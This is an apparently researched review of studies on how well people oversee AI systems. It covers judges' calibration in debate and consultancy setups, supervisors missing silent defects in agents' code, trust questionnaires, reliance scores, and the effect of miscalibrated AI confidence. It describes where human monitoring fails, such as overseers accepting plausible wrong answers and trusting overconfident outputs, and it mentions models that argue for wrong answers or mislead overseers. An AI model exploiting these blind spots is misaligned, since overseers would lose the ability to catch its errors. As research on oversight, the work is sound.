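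In the other experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after questioning GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read both sides were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but had worse Brier scores overall (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't read both sides trusted the model more, and that this usually paid off because the model was right 75% of the time. A score that rewards trust in a mostly reliable model can thus be worse for people who are better at catching its mistakes. (These scores may not be comparable with Rahman and colleagues', because some researchers add up the errors for both answers, which doubles the score.)

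### Supervising agents

People who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, usually see a finished product and perhaps a record of the steps, but no opposing argument. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants often felt confident while missing silent defects, faults that the automatic checks don't catch. They did two rounds of three tasks, with one silent defect per round, and learned after the first round how their solutions had done.

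They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Their confidence was only 0.18 points higher for defects they fixed than for those they missed in the first round, and 0.28 points higher in the second.

Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, so a lack of checking was seldom the reason. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In one task, the agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. Someone who has run several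 tests has a reason to feel confident, even if none of the tests could have found the defect.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 out of 5 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, the ratings were 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But people gave these ratings at the end of each task, and finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend detectably more time or run detectably more tests than others.

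*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that finds answers on the web. In one experiment, 12 employees of a technology company judged its finished answers using three kinds of summary. The published percentages imply that they correctly judged 33 of 36 right answers but only 36 of 69 wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said this was because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

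The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, and tested it with another group of 12. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a useful gain in accuracy, but the interface may also have made some people surer of wrong answers. If the study had measured only speed and confidence, the interface would have looked like a clear success.

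### Rewarding honest probabilities

Like the Brier score, the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used gives judges the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. If a judge believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88 before the penalty for extra rounds. Reporting 90% gives −1.10 and reporting 99% gives −2.00. But the researchers paid judges by the hour and used the scores only to rank them. A judge near the bottom of a ranking may prefer to report extreme probabilities in the hope of moving up, although this is less tempting when the ranking depends on an average over many sessions.

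Recchia and colleagues paid 39 of their freelancers an extra $15 each time they gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. Someone who was 60% sure of an answer would earn the same by reporting 60% or 100%, so the bonus gave people a reason to research carefully but not to report their confidence honestly. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in this group, which makes laziness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out exaggeration.

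Letting judges decide when to stop can also distort their final confidence. If a judge's confidence fluctuates between rounds and she stops when it feels high enough, her last rating will tend to be one of the higher ones. Judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. Fixing the number of rounds, as Khan and Rahman and their colleagues did, avoids this problem.

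### Known answers and few judges

Researchers can score confidence only if they know the right answer, but oversight matters most when nobody knows it. Hiding a story from the judge only partly recreates that situation, because the debaters can still quote the story, which settles most questions. People judging a new scientific claim may have no such text. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell. Judges who are well calibrated when they can rely on verified quotes may be badly calibrated without them.

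The models in these debates and consultancies are also old, and today's models may argue better. Khan and colleagues found that as models became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. People who consult a current model might therefore be more confident in its wrong answers than Rahman and colleagues' judges were.

A study can also have many judgements but few judges. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges made about 45 judgements each. If differences between judges accounted for 5% of the variation in whether answers were right, those 953 judgements would measure overall accuracy about as precisely as one judgement from each of 300 people. This affects the comparison between debate and consultancy less, because every judge did both. But judges differed most when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, so average accuracy is a poor guide to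 how well a particular overseer would cope with a misleading model.

### How often the AI is wrong

The consultants in Rahman and colleagues' study were wrong about half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might in practice. Judges' final accuracy was about 84% when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their overall accuracy would be 70%, the same as with debate. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing debate with a model that argues for the answer it actually favours. They knew of no published experiment in which another method had improved human judges' performance more than a modern model of this kind.

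The agent's error rate also affects whether overseers look overconfident. Suppose overseers accept 92% of the agent's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, roughly as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, and say they are 85% sure of every answer they accept.

| Share of the agent's answers that are wrong | Share of accepted answers that are right | Error in saying 85% |
|---|---|---|
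| 67%, as in the experiment | 49% | Overconfident by 36 points |
| 25% | 85% | None |
| 5% | 97% | Underconfident by 12 points |

The overseers are equally good at spotting errors in every row. A level of confidence that would be too high in the experiment could be too low at work, because people who use a fairly reliable agent every day have learned to expect right answers. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling participants how often the agent is wrong in the test.

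In practice, people may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If overseers caught only 9% of errors and the agent was wrong 5% of the time, about 95% of the answers they accepted would still be right. Their confidence would look justified even though they missed 91% of the errors, so studies should report calibration and the share of wrong answers caught as separate measures.

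## Comparing trust ratings with reliance

People can trust an AI without following it, or follow it for reasons other than trust. An overseer who approves nearly everything a model produces may trust it, or she may have ten minutes left before a deadline, and her approvals would look the same in either case. Self-reported trust is therefore an uncertain sign of how well people use an AI, though researchers often treat it as one.

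### An attitude and a behaviour

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help people reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose.

Two studies both claimed to measure trust. One counted how often people went along with an AI's judgement of hotel reviews, and found that explanations increased trust. The other gave people a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm, and found that explanations made no difference to trust. The results may not conflict, because only the second study measured an attitude.

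Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, risk and people's confidence in their own ability. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and an overseer accepts 70% of each. If she trusts it more and accepts 90% of each, she lets through 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. She is worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, criticise research on explanations for concentrating on getting people to accept right answers and neglecting the need to help them reject wrong ones. A study that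 reports only higher trust, as *Neural Transparency* did for its display of a chatbot's traits, does not show whether the chatbot deserved it. Schuff and colleagues' statistical model linked higher trust to worse predictions, so trust may even accompany poorer understanding.

### What trust questionnaires ask

| Questionnaire | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) | 12 statements, five of them negative, such as "The system is deceptive" |
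| Short form (S-TIAS) | Three statements: they are confident in the system, it is reliable, and they can trust it |
| Körber's questionnaire | 19 statements on reliability and competence, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, and trust itself |
| Items made up for one study | Often a single statement, such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" |

The TIAS dates from 2000 and is the most widely used of about 30 such scales. People rate each of its 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and researchers reverse the scores on negative items before averaging. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on two samples of 270 Americans. Each person read a short scenario about an AI system, such as a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. In some versions the assistant had found a good plan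 last time, and in others it had recommended one with poor reception or hidden that companies had paid to appear first. TIAS scores were at least 1.5 standard deviations higher for the better systems, and strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system.

McGrath and colleagues then gave the three best-performing statements to about half of another 362 people, while the rest answered the full scale. The short form separated good assistants from bad ones slightly better than the full one did, and it predicted intentions about as well. It is also short enough to use repeatedly during a session. But scores from the two versions aren't comparable. When the assistant had performed badly, the average was 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short one.

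Nobody in these studies used an AI system. The questions about intentions included "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is close in meaning to "I can trust the system", so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) therefore describes both versions as predictors of willingness to rely, and warns against treating trust as a measure of competence.

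The short form also drops every statement about deception and harm, which may matter a great deal to an overseer. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is highly capable but suspects that it misleads her, and answers 6 to all 12 statements. Her short-form score is 6. The full scale reverses the five negative statements, so those answers count as 2s and her score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or 4.3. Someone with no strong views who answers 4 throughout would score almost the same, 4.0. Visser and colleagues argue that distrust may be a separate dimension from trust, so that a person can have high levels of both and "trust but verify". McGrath and colleagues found that the positive and negative items formed two groups, though they caution that the negative wording alone could have caused this. Reporting the averages of the positive and negative items separately requires no extra data and would reveal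 this overseer's suspicion.

Körber's questionnaire offers more detail. Researchers can score its parts separately or add them into a total, and they have mostly used the parts on reliability and trust, according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. McGrath and colleagues didn't test this questionnaire, so anyone who uses it needs separate evidence that it works for the AI system in question. The review also describes a questionnaire on which people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will meet stated criteria. Researchers could compare these estimates directly with the robot's record.

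Items made up for one study are the hardest to interpret. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adapted four statements from older scales about business relationships, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". It is hard to know what people mean when they agree with this about a program that spots fake hotel reviews. Answers to the four items were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.89), but that doesn't show what the items measured.

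### Scoring reliance when people answer first

If people simply see an AI's advice and then answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who gives the same answer as the AI followed it or would have chosen that answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. They discard the cases in which the first answer matched the advice, and compute two scores from the rest:

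relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Ten experiments used the first score, nine used the second, and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions.

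Suppose the overseer and a colleague both rate their trust in a model at 5 out of 7. Each disagrees with the model on 20 two-choice questions. In each case, the model is right on 12 of the 20 and the person is right on 8.

| | Overseer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model is right | 8 of 12 (RAIR 0.67) | 5 of 12 (RAIR 0.42) |
| Holds firm when the model is wrong | 4 of 8 (RSR 0.50) | 7 of 8 (RSR 0.88) |
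| Right final answers | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The overseer and the colleague have identical trust ratings and final accuracy, but the overseer lets through four of the model's errors and the colleague only one. The colleague would be the better choice when the model's errors do the most damage, and the overseer would be better when ignoring good advice is the greater risk. These numbers are small, though, and holding firm in 4 of 8 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

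Neither score means much alone. Someone who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR of 1 but a RAIR of 0, and someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement averages 0.50 on both. On two-choice questions, 1 − RSR is the share of wrong advice that a person adopts, so the two scores add up to more than 1 only if that person adopts a larger share of right advice than of wrong advice. The overseer's scores add up to 1.17 and the colleague's to 1.29.

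This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They had 199 people judge 16 hotel reviews each, with advice from a program that was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, average RAIR was 0.30 and average RSR was 0.72, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people adopted right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart and tended to keep their first answers. When the program highlighted the words behind its judgement, the figures were 39% and 31%, a modest sign that people could tell right advice from wrong. Average trust was almost the same with highlighting (4.40) as without it (4.45), so the trust ratings did not reflect this change.

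People who trusted the program more followed it more often, adopting more of its correct advice but also giving up more of their own correct answers. But they rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how often they had just followed the program.

Explanations can likewise improve one score at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people's RAIR was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations that only listed features, but their RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide (0.3 to 32.9 and 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points), so the size of either effect is very uncertain. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations improved overall reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with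 them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI a little more, whether or not it was right.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first values a house at $300,000, sees an AI's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $375,000 has a weight of 0.75. The weight doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

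### When people preferred the design that hid more errors

The best-known demonstration that people can trust the worse design more is a 2020 food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants caught more of a simulated AI's errors when it showed photographs of similar plates, but trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Most also preferred the version with ingredient lists (63%) and found it more helpful (68%). In one example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a row of photographs of fries made the mistake easy to see.

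The preferred design, ingredient lists, was worse only when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people scored 81% with ingredient lists and 78% with photographs, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the AI was right three times in four, overall accuracy works out at about 73% with ingredient lists and 74% with photographs. The choice of design therefore matters much more for catching errors, which is the purpose of oversight, than for average performance.

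Higher trust sometimes went with higher accuracy, even in this experiment. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5) and were also more accurate (74% against 68%). Preferences also depended on the task. When other participants predicted the AI's decisions instead of making their own, 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had to study the explanations to make predictions and so liked the easier kind, whereas people making their own decisions could skim the ingredient lists and take them as evidence that the AI was competent. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

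### Accuracy and confidence that rose at different times

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence three times for each puzzle.

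| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation, either a written argument or a heatmap of the image, then raised their confidence without making them any more accurate. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanation helped and the answer did not. The rise in confidence was small, however, and no student made a third attempt without an explanation, so part of the rise may come from looking at the same puzzle again.

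The paper's appendix gives counts for 206 puzzles on which a student's first answer differed from the AI's, which allow a rough estimate of the two reliance scores. Accuracy on these puzzles almost exactly matches the figures in the table, which suggests that the table covers only disagreements. The AI was right on 108 of the 206, or 52%, although the researchers had told students that it was about 76% accurate. After seeing its answer, students were right on 70 of those 108, a RAIR of 0.65. When the AI was wrong, about 76 first answers had been right, but only 33 final answers were, so RSR was roughly 0.43. After students saw the explanations, the counts of correct final answers were 67 and 33, so the explanations did not help them recognise wrong answers.

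Students' initial confidence was still related to whether they followed the AI. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer in 82% of cases if their initial confidence was 1 and in 36% if it was 5. This doesn't show that they relied on the AI sensibly, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer will resist good advice.

In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ratings did identify the best design, contrary to the usual warnings about them. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six. Students who read the AI's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The students who read the AI's explanations also gave the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. But the differences in trust were not significant, and students who saw the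 AI's probabilities reported slightly more trust than those who read an expert's explanations (4.00 against 3.80), despite being less accurate (47.0% against 55.5%). Even with the best design, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

### When the AI states its own confidence

An AI's answers can also come with confidence estimates, so that people can accept the high-confidence answers and check the rest. This works if the estimates are well calibrated, but if they are unrelated to accuracy, people will accept errors and waste time checking correct answers.

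*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), an experiment presented at the AAAI conference on AI, gave 184 people advice on logic puzzles with either well-calibrated or miscalibrated confidence scores. The advice improved accuracy by 20% (95% interval 18% to 23%) when the scores were well calibrated, but by only 2% (0% to 4%) when they were miscalibrated. People tended to accept high-confidence recommendations even when they were wrong, and to reject correct ones when miscalibrated scores were low.

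People also found the AI more useful when its confidence was well calibrated (p = 0.002), so these ratings reflected a real difference in quality. But they also found it more useful when its stated confidence was high (p < 0.001). A developer who chose between designs based on perceived usefulness could therefore end up with an overconfident AI that leads people to accept more of its mistakes.

### Following advice for other reasons

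Records of behaviour can be as misleading as trust ratings. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People followed its wrong answers less often when they could earn more for being right, and when its explanations took less effort to check. A person might therefore follow an AI simply because checking it isn't worth the effort. Time pressure and indifference to the result should also make people less likely to check. A laboratory participant on a fixed fee and a doctor with a patient may trust the same system equally but follow it at very different rates.

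Low reliance also has other causes. In a study of 249 people, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that those who overestimated their own performance on logic questions relied too little on an AI. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate but didn't change their trust in the AI. It seemed to help people who had overrated themselves, but those who had underrated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately afterwards.

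Accidental agreement can hide differences in how much people rely on a model. Suppose the overseer and her colleague each answered 100 questions and initially agreed with the model on 80. Their final answers might match the model's on 92 and 86 questions, which looks similar, even though she switched to the model's answer in 60% of her disagreements with it and the colleague in only 30%.

Discarding the agreements solves this problem but leaves out the errors that a person shares with the AI. These errors may be the most dangerous, because nothing prompts the person to look again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A study of oversight should therefore count shared errors separately.

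Asking for an answer first may also change what people do. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people may become attached to their first answer, or be better able to spot bad advice because they have already worked on the question. Overseers usually see the model's output before they form a view, so these scores could make them look more independent than they are at work.

### What a trust rating can add

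Trust ratings carry some information about behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI, but does not show whether they followed the right recommendations.

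A trust rating is most useful when there is no behaviour to observe or when the behaviour has several possible explanations. Before a hospital introduces an AI system, low trust among its staff may be a sign that they will avoid it. If the hospital then makes the system compulsory, a questionnaire can show who objects to it when usage records can't. And if a doctor keeps rejecting good advice, comparing her trust in the system with her confidence in her own diagnoses may show whether she doubts the system or overrates herself. Evidence of the system's accuracy might help if she doubts it, and feedback on her own accuracy might help if she overrates herself.

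Trust ratings can also help determine when to intervene, since a system that waited for people to reject good advice would step in too late. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw explanations supporting an AI's answer when their trust was low. The researchers expected this to reduce the rejection of good advice without increasing the acceptance of bad advice by as much.

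Suspicion is worth recording even when it doesn't affect behaviour. An overseer who approves every output but strongly agrees that "the system is deceptive" may have noticed a pattern across outputs, even though no single one gave her grounds to reject it. Her approvals would look the same as a satisfied user's, and the three-item scale doesn't include the deception question that would distinguish them.
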